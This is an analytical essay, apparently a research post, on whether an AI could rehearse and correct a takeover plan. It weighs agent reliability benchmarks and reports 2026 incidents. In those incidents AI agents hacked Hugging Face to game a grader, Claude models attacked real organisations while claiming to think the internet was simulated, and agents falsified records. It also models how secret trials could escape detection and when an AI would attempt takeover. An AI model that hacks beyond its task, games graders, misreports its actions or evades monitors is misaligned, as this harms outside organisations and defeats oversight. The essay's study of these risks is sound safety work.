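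One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. The engineers found their mistake within about a week, but they had to send the correction through the antenna they had misdirected. They estimated where it was pointing and kept sending commands until late February. In December, three sets of commands were useless because the operators had left out a required signal.

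The engineers had prepared for losing contact by programming the lander in January 1982 to transmit on its own if it received no commands for about eight weeks. They listened for this signal in February 1983 and heard nothing, probably because the backup used the same antenna. In April, JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that they probably couldn't restore contact.

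Yudkowsky discusses the case in his essay and compares software updates for a space probe to the wings of an aeroplane. Wings hold an aeroplane up but don't make it weightless, so it falls if they stop working. This seems right, although Viking 1 also shows how useful remote correction can be. Earlier in 1982 the engineers had partly restored the batteries by radio, and the lander lasted more than six years.

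Each correction could destroy the means of making the next one. If that risk is 1% per update, the chance of losing contact at some point in 50 updates is about 40%. NASA also lost Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter, in November 2006 after a mistake in a computer update that June. Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* reports that staff had followed the standard procedures, but that these weren't good enough to catch the mistake.

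### The fallacy of composition

Even if an AI could retry most parts of a takeover, it might not be able to retry the takeover as a whole. Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one chance to prepare properly for war, because French soldiers will fight German soldiers many times and losing one soldier won't defeat the country. Yudkowsky calls this a *fallacy of composition*, the mistake of assuming that a whole has a property because its parts have it. France could recover from losing a fight, but after losing the war in 1940 it couldn't go back and build better defences. Similarly, NASA had no doubt fixed many errors in Mars Observer before the one that destroyed it.

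France had feedback as well. Its commanders thought a German army would need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, and more probably a week, which would give them time to move troops into its path. The Germans had organised the crossing carefully and kept French aircraft away, and the French response came too late.

Yudkowsky's argument is about humanity's attempt to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but it applies equally to an AI's attempt to take over. Even if an AI can send a second email when the first one fails, it can't undo a failed attack on a government.

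Being able to retry parts of a plan helps even when the whole plan gets only one attempt. In the table, retries within that attempt raise the 20-step plan's chance of success from 12% to 82%. A plan is one-shot if it can't be tried again after it fails, whether failure is likely or unlikely. One commenter suggests that people who argue about the essay mostly disagree about how closely earlier trials must resemble the final attempt to make success likely. For a takeover, the resemblance would be weakest where people have to decide whether to give up power.

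### Correction after the first visible step

An AI's ability to correct its plan would probably fall sharply once people could see that something was wrong. Until then, most failures would look ordinary, such as a supplier turning down an order or a program crashing, and the AI could try again or do without. As long as nobody connects these failures, they meet the conditions for a useful retry fairly well.

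The first openly hostile step uses up the plan's surprise, and a retry can't restore it. In May 1940 German glider troops captured Eben-Emael, a Belgian fort whose guns covered a key bridge. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out, they had trained for the attack. Their success shows that a rehearsed part of a plan can work the first time against a real enemy. But if the attack had failed, the garrison would have been watching for another one from the air.

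After a first attempt, an AI would lose the advantage of surprise, and officials might also stop following their normal routines, question orders they would have passed on the day before, and cut off systems they no longer trusted. A second attempt on the same people would then be less likely to work. The AI might also lose its ability to correct mistakes, as Viking's engineers did, if its copies depended on networks that people could disconnect or that its own actions might damage.

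Other advantages would last longer. An AI would keep any machines that people couldn't switch off, and physical steps with wide margins for error would still work. It would also start to learn how people really respond to a takeover, which no simulation could show it. If it could revise its plan in seconds, it might correct mistakes much faster than governments could exploit them. In Seoul, for example, more than two and a half hours passed between the declaration of martial law and the Assembly's vote.

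But a planner can see a problem in time and still be unable to fix it. In Seoul, explaining the delayed helicopter flights would have meant revealing the plan, and in Moscow the committee had no other troops it could rely on.

The people opposing the AI could correct their mistakes too. One of the essay's commenters observes that a best-of-five match favours the stronger of two intelligent players more than a single contest does. Someone who wins 40% of single games wins only 32% of best-of-five matches. An AI weaker than its opponents would therefore do better to settle everything in one quick action, which would leave it little time for corrections. A stronger AI, or one that learned more from each round than people did, could risk a long struggle, and the lack of a rehearsal would matter much less.

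## How dependable AI agents are on a first attempt

How much an AI would need retries depends on how often it succeeds on its first attempt. Researchers can measure this for today's *AI agents*, language models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor for tasks with many steps. The best agents now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person days, but they fail at many much shorter ones. The same agent may also succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next.

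### At least once, every time, or the first time

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. In an example from *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), an agent rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. It has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.3^3), but a 34% chance of succeeding all three times (0.7^3).

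For a one-shot action, only pass@1 matters, the chance that the first attempt works. Other measures suit repeated attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works, is useful to a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep the one that works, while pass^k, the chance that all k attempts work, matters to an airline that rebooks thousands of passengers. An agent whose plans work 1% of the time has a pass@100 of 63%, but that helps only someone who can tell which plans work. A covert planner would have to identify a working plan using an imperfect simulator.

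Pass@1 is an average over many tasks, so it can hide large differences between them. The research organisation METR runs each of its test tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares an agent like this with one that has a 50% chance of success on every task. It assumes that the first agent also has a 50% chance on each task where its results were mixed.

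| Agent | First attempt works | At least one of six works | All six work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| A third always, a third never, a third even | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The second agent would be much more useful to a planner who knew which tasks it always completes. An AI might learn which tasks it always completes from its ordinary work and build a plan from them, but it couldn't learn this about tasks that nobody had ever given it.

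### Consistency across repeated runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. It reports that many papers give only pass@1, too often from a single run. Several other 2026 studies measured consistency directly. For example, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them every time, sometimes or never.

Recent agents are fairly consistent at some office work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions in one test correctly on all five attempts. The questions require a model to find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard, the model would have to be right 91% of the time to get this result. More probably, many of the questions are easy for it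 and a few are nearly impossible.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents multi-stage analytical tasks, with three attempts at each. It labels each task "go", "divert" or "stop". On the "stop" tasks, whenever OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got every decision right on one attempt, it did so on all three. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. If the labels mean what they seem to, agents were worst at changing course, which a planner would have to do well to correct a plan during execution.

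An agent can also succeed every time but do the task differently each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this a lack of *trajectory consistency* and points out that it changes how an agent can fail. It would also make rehearsals less informative, since success by one route is weak evidence that another would work.

### METR's time horizon

An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert, not by how long the agent works. It has more than a hundred tasks, mainly involving software. It times people on most of them and runs the agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The *80% time horizon* is the time at which it crosses 80%.

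*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

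In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, though other readings of METR's chart are nearer 3 hours.

In November, METR updated the chart with longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Presumably, this means they succeed on tasks of that length about 50% of the time. This time horizon reportedly doubles about every 3.6 months.

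These figures probably overstate how reliable a model would be on a first attempt. Before testing a new model, METR's staff try it on a small, separate set of tasks, choose the software that will run it, and fix faults unrelated to its ability. They often have to restart runs because the equipment or a task breaks. A model that had only one attempt, in a setting nobody had prepared for it, would get none of this help.

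Some apparent successes also come from exploiting the test. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

### From 50% to 99%

An AI plotting a takeover might accept a 50% chance of success for the whole plan, but not for each step, because the risk of failure grows with each step. The length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time therefore matters more than the length it can complete half the time.

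The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this in 2025. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional 50% horizon, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*). Setting this equal to *p* gives the horizon at success rate *p*:

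*T* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon is only 3 or 4 hours, and if its true 50% horizon is above 16 hours, the formula overestimates the 80% horizon by even more.

In his February 2026 essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts that his model was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible one, the *Weibull distribution*, in which the risk of a fatal mistake can rise or fall as the task goes on. The risk fell for every AI model he examined. An agent that gets through the first hour without a fatal mistake is less likely to make one in the second, perhaps because it has understood the task. So agents do better on very long tasks than Ord had estimated, and worse on short ones.

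The Weibull distribution has an extra number, *k*, which was about 0.6 for most of the AI models. The horizon at success rate *p* becomes

*T* × (ln(*p*) / ln(0.5))^(1/*k*)

which is the same as Ord's formula when *k* is 1. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two give:

| Success rate | Constant risk | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
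| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

The measured 80% horizon lies between the two models' estimates. Their estimates differ far more at 99%, where no measurements exist to choose between them. Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's curve, which fitted the data slightly better but gave a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, and he calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

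METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row. Mistakes in the test would also heavily affect the result. If the marking program rejected correct answers on one task in fifty, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

### Real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Ordinary work is messier, and agents do much worse at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

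Naam used such figures to estimate 80% horizons for work inside two AI companies. He got about 9 minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's human testers are skilled but new to each task, and an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times as fast. Allowing for this still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. An agent's score on a tidy test therefore seems a poor guide to its first attempt at a messy job, especially one as messy as a takeover.

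Agents do even worse on tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test from METR's November update in which models designed new ways to evaluate AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Unfamiliar games

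Much of a takeover would be new to the AI attempting it. The best-known test of how agents cope with unfamiliar situations is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the test, says people can solve every game.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

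The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information it keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With this adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

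TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI's engineers looked into the memory settings because Sol's low scores on the test puzzled them. Sol had already solved longstanding problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A very capable system can evidently have a serious weakness in its set-up that its makers notice only when they try it on something new. An AI planning a takeover could have such a weakness without knowing it.

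Other results from the same test favour the AI. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. In a separate set-up that let it write programs, it built small models of the games and, in at least one game, checked their predictions against what it saw. These results support Ruthenis's view that a clever AI could learn a new system from few experiments. But Astra still learned by acting in the games. ARC Prize also cautions that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

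### How fast reliability is improving

AI agents' failure rates are falling quickly, so the 2026 figures may not hold for later agents. OpenAI's success rate on its two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. In a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Astra completed a cyberattack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that fails about seven times in ten is a poor choice for a plan that has to work the first time, but agents can do damage well before they are dependable, as they did when they broke into real companies in 2026.

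Developers may be able to make agents more consistent without making them much cleverer. When pass@k is much higher than pass@1, an agent can already find solutions but doesn't produce them every time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that further training can then make the successful behaviour more likely, and that pass@k doesn't set an upper limit on what the agent could do after training.

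High-reliability horizons will probably grow along with the 50% horizon. METR expects this because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. Hamilton also found that *k* hardly changed as models improved, and if *k* stays the same, every horizon doubles at the same rate.

If the 99% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a seventeenfold disagreement about its current length changes the forecast by little more than a year. Suppose a planner needs 99% reliability on a task that takes a person a 40-hour week. If the horizon is now 14 minutes, reaching 40 hours takes between seven and eight doublings, or about 27 months. Starting from 50 seconds, it takes about 41 months. Naam argues that horizons for real work are growing much more slowly than METR's, so both estimates could be far too short.

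For the rehearsal dilemma, this means that an AI like today's would very probably fail at a long plan that had to work the first time, but its successors might not. Their reliability would come largely from trial and error, as premise 1 says, but developers would run most of the trials openly, on ordinary tasks. The main method, reinforcement learning, works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use where success is difficult to define or slow to confirm, as in predicting whether a general will stay loyal.

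## Whether live rehearsal would be noticed

Developers train AI agents openly on ordinary tasks, but an AI that needed to practise a takeover would have to do so secretly. Premise 3 is that people would notice such a rehearsal and stop it. The AI's chance of escaping notice depends on how many trials it needs and how likely people are to notice each one.

### The chance that every trial stays hidden

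If people notice each trial with probability *d*, and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all stay hidden is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

This is the zero-failure formula with detection in place of failure. The table applies it to the number of straight successes needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan has a given reliability.

| Reliability to show | Trials | All hidden if *d* is 0.1% | All hidden if *d* is 1% | All hidden if *d* is 5% |
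|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 97% | 75% | 23% |
| 95% | 59 | 94% | 55% | 5% |
| 99% | 299 | 74% | 5% | about 1 in 5 million |

To show with 95% confidence that a plan fails less than 5% of the time, a planner needs 59 trials without a failure. If each trial has a 5% chance of being noticed, the planner has only about a 5% chance of finishing all 59 unnoticed. The chance is about the same if both rates are 1%, because ruling out a lower failure rate takes more trials. So a planner can usually rule out a given failure rate in secret only if the chance of each trial being noticed is much lower than that failure rate.

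Defenders therefore don't have to catch most trials. If they notice one in twenty, they will on average catch the planner at the twentieth. A planner who needs only a few trials is harder to catch. At that rate, five trials all stay hidden 77% of the time, and the first few repairs usually improve a plan the most.

Noticing a trial helps only if someone recognises it as dangerous and acts. Suppose people see half of all trials, recognise a fifth of those as dangerous, and act on half of the ones they recognise. They would then stop only 5% of trials (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5).

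The trials may not be independent, because a monitor that misses one trial may miss similar ones for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that the defenders' monitoring catches 10% of trials and an even chance that it can't detect this kind of trial at all. It still catches 5% on average, but the chance that 59 trials all stay hidden is about 50%, instead of the 5% it would be if the trials were independent.

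Other connections between trials help the defenders. One odd event looks like an accident, but ten similar ones may not. Someone who catches the last trial may also find the earlier ones in the records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. The test was set up without internet access, and some of its tasks were impossible. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program they thought would mark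 their work.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. At about this time, an internal team sees an agent doing so. |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to a hacking test. They advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service. Staff find that agents have taken control of it and shut it down. |
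| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and locks them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI's staff to connect their own agents with the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role. |

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, those who investigated in June knew that agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise this was happening or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the public announcement.

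Hugging Face did better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring software, which uses language models, combined several separate signals and flagged the attack. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI's staff then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details they had found, but it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

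The agents also misunderstood their target. They already had correct answers to their tasks but thought OpenAI's marking program would check how they had got them. The program didn't check this, so the attack did nothing for their scores. A live trial is of little use to a planner who can't see the result, which is presumably why days of experiments by hundreds of agents didn't correct the mistake. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, and it never sees the mark.

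### Break-ins that Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

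Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry that programmers around the world use. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real computers. As far as Anthropic reports, nobody traced the package to an AI test until the company searched its records.

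The first search missed another incident. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January. The company then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR (2026) also searched its own tests and had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders as of the end of August.

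| Incident | Who discovered it | Time until the developer knew | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 9 days | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Three Anthropic incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in its first search | up to about 3 months | up to about 3 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, in August | about 7 months | more than 7 months |

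A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally checked only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished. If a developer checks 10% of its records and catches half of the harmful actions in those records, *d* is 5%.

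Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and the company doesn't report that anyone recognised any of them at the time as an AI breaking into real systems. If each run had a 35% chance of being recognised, all seven would go unrecognised only about 5% of the time. The true chance was probably lower than 35%, although four of the runs attacked the same organisation and so hardly count as independent. Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal what they had done, and a planner that did try would be harder to catch.

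We can't use these delays to estimate how often people miss such actions, because the table includes only incidents that someone found. The incidents do suggest that larger actions are noticed sooner. Hundreds of agents overran an internal service and then alarmed a second company within days, while a few single agents went unrecognised for months. A rehearsal of one small step might resemble Anthropic's incidents, but a rehearsal of a whole takeover would be much bigger than the attack on Hugging Face.

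### Real targets that agents called simulated

Some of these agents may have thought they were attacking imaginary organisations. If an agent mistook a real company for part of an exercise, the attack was an accident, and clearer instructions can partly fix the problem. The problem is harder to fix if the agent knew the company was real.

Anthropic at first favoured the innocent explanation, saying in its July announcement that Claude believed the systems it found were part of the exercise, as its instructions implied. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

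Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a later assessment, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also reran the incident from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less sure than it claimed.

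Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the task. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck.

OpenAI's agents knew they had left the exercise. One noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Redwood Research reports that agents joined the attack even though they realised it was unethical and outside their task.

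So the innocent explanation may cover some of what Anthropic's models did, but not the attack on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It seems to have favoured whichever conclusion let it continue, and it could have done so without making an honest mistake or deliberately lying.

Zarncke argued that an AI can't be sure its makers haven't put it in a simulated world. If it can't tell a real target from a fake one, it doesn't know whether a trial has taught it anything about the real world, which would seriously handicap its planning. Defenders could also plant fake targets and watch them. If one in twenty tempting targets were a closely watched fake, the fakes alone would make *d* about 5%.

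On the other hand, an AI planning a takeover could escape notice by claiming to think its environment is simulated. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated and the run as causing no real harm. The same reasoning could mislead the monitors every time, so trials are not fully independent. Anthropic also has monitors that block actions while an agent is working, and it says these catch such behaviour reliably, though it had the advantage of building them after the incidents.

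### What the companies did next

People responded quickly once they understood what had happened. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the hacking test and cut off most of the connections its agents had used. By 23 July it had shut down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible for the attack, and two days later it stopped training the model involved and others derived from it. In August it paused some other training for two weeks. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading companies to announce such a pause.

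Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It also paused its riskier training of unreleased models for several weeks, partly in response to another incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took actions that nobody had authorised.

By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted the tests and most of the training, with new safeguards. Outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual protections must now check that each test environment is sealed, confirm that the task is possible, state which targets are allowed and watch the agent as it works. OpenAI is adding stricter isolation and more monitoring of its agents' reasoning.

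Both companies also brought in outsiders. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators more than a thousand full records over six days at its offices. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks and access to records from before and after the incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically.

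The events of 2026 therefore give Premise 3 some support. Live actions by AI agents were discovered, and companies stopped the models involved, but only after the agents had done real damage. One discovery also led to most of the others. If OpenAI's agents had been less conspicuous, Anthropic might not have searched its records that summer.

### Whether accidents amount to practice

None of these incidents has been shown to be practice for a takeover. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with one another or tried to escape oversight. In the records METR and Redwood examined, whenever agents discussed falsifying their records, the aim was to fool the marking program, not people.

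The investigation had limits, though. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records. The false entries the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones.

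The agents ran live trials of a sort to rehearse cheating on a test. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results, and a few recruited volunteers for this. An AI with larger aims could use the same method, and each experiment would look like another case of an agent cheating.

Accidents can work as practice only if something carries the lessons from one run to the next, because an agent usually forgets everything when its run ends. The OpenAI incident shows two ways this can happen. Agents left files behind, and on 19 July agents running a different model used some of them to regain control of an internal service. Training can also carry lessons forward. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to cheat in the hacking test.

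Anthropic tested this second possibility by deliberately training a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies. It also tried to get round safety monitoring. The same model had behaved much better before this training. A model can get this kind of practice without having a plan and without anyone intending it. Developers who tolerate small amounts of cheating because each case seems harmless may be training a model in skills and habits that it could later use for something worse.

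Removing whatever the monitors catch may not be enough. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used and erased their messages. Agents found new routes within about a day of the tests restarting. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the old message system existed, so the model still had a habit of looking for such systems after the service was fixed.

Correction can also make the remaining problems harder to see. Suppose a model has 50 obvious bad habits, which monitors catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If developers remove every habit the monitors catch, 5 obvious ones and 45 subtle ones remain. The monitors caught half of the original habits but, at the same rates, will catch only 18% of those left. This can happen even if the model never learns to hide anything. If training also punishes the model for thoughts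 that alarm a monitor, it may learn to stop writing them down. Anthropic tries to avoid training models on their own reasoning for this reason, but discovered in the spring of 2026 that it had accidentally done so in some runs.

The arithmetic assumes that developers remove habits one at a time. They can also look for a common cause, and fixing it might remove habits that no monitor has caught. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating. Staff had to fix the flagged tasks before using them again, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some later warnings as false alarms, and faulty tasks stayed in use.

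Anthropic has some evidence that broader correction works. Adding more training in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test held out of training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the older model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after saying they were in a simulation. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do to a real company.

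## Whether an AI would act on an unreliable plan

The conclusion of the numbered argument is that an AI with an unreliable plan would either hold back or try and fail. The difference matters a great deal to the people it would attack. Which one happens depends on what the AI could gain or lose and how well it can judge its chances.

### The chance of success at which an AI would act

*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists three conditions for an AI to seek power. The AI must be able to plan, have goals that extend far into the future, and have incentives that make seeking power its best choice. The difficulty of rehearsing a takeover mainly affects the third condition.

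Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at *S*, a failed one at *F*, and its best alternative, such as waiting, at *W*. If its plan works with probability *p*, an attempt is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. An AI that maximises expected value will act when this is more than *W*, which means when

*p* > (*W* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If *S* is 1 and *F* is 0, the threshold is *W*. An AI that values waiting at 0.6 needs a plan with a more than 60% chance of working, but one that values waiting at 0.1 will act on any plan with a chance above 10%. So whether a plan is too unreliable to try depends on how much the AI values waiting.

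*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* describes an AI that has a lot to lose because it wants one paperclip and already has it. Ruling the world would only let it check that the paperclip is still there. If its present situation is worth 99% as much to it as a successful takeover, and it would lose the paperclip if a takeover failed, it needs a plan that works more than 99% of the time.

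The essay also points out that an AI may not want the kind of takeover it could achieve. Someone who would accept a flourishing kingdom might not want one ruined by nuclear war. If the expected damage halves *S* from 1 to 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.4, the threshold rises from 40% to 80%. An AI may also dislike some of the steps, such as lying or killing. If taking them lowers the value of success and failure alike by 0.3, the threshold rises by 30 percentage points when *S* is 1.

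At the other extreme, an AI might value control of the galaxy a million times more than anything it could get peacefully. If a peaceful life were its only alternative, it would attempt a takeover at odds of one in a million. But if waiting would give it a 60% chance of eventually taking over, its threshold for acting now would again be 60%, however ambitious it is.

### What waiting is worth

An AI may be unable to wait long for a more reliable plan. Its developers might replace it within months or retrain it to have different goals, or a rival AI with other goals might take over first. Some people expect that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, because more capable systems are coming and it won't get a better opportunity.

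But waiting can also improve an AI's chances, since it may become more capable or gain access to more equipment. Suppose its plan would work 10% of the time today and 80% of the time in five years, with no improvement after that. Each year it also risks losing the opportunity for good, which it considers as bad as a failed takeover. The last three columns show its overall chance of taking over for three levels of that yearly risk:

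| Years it waits | Plan's chance of working | 5% yearly risk | 20% yearly risk | 70% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 29% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 32% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 65% | 56% | 33% | 2% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 31% | under 1% |
| 5 | 80% | 62% | 26% | under 1% |

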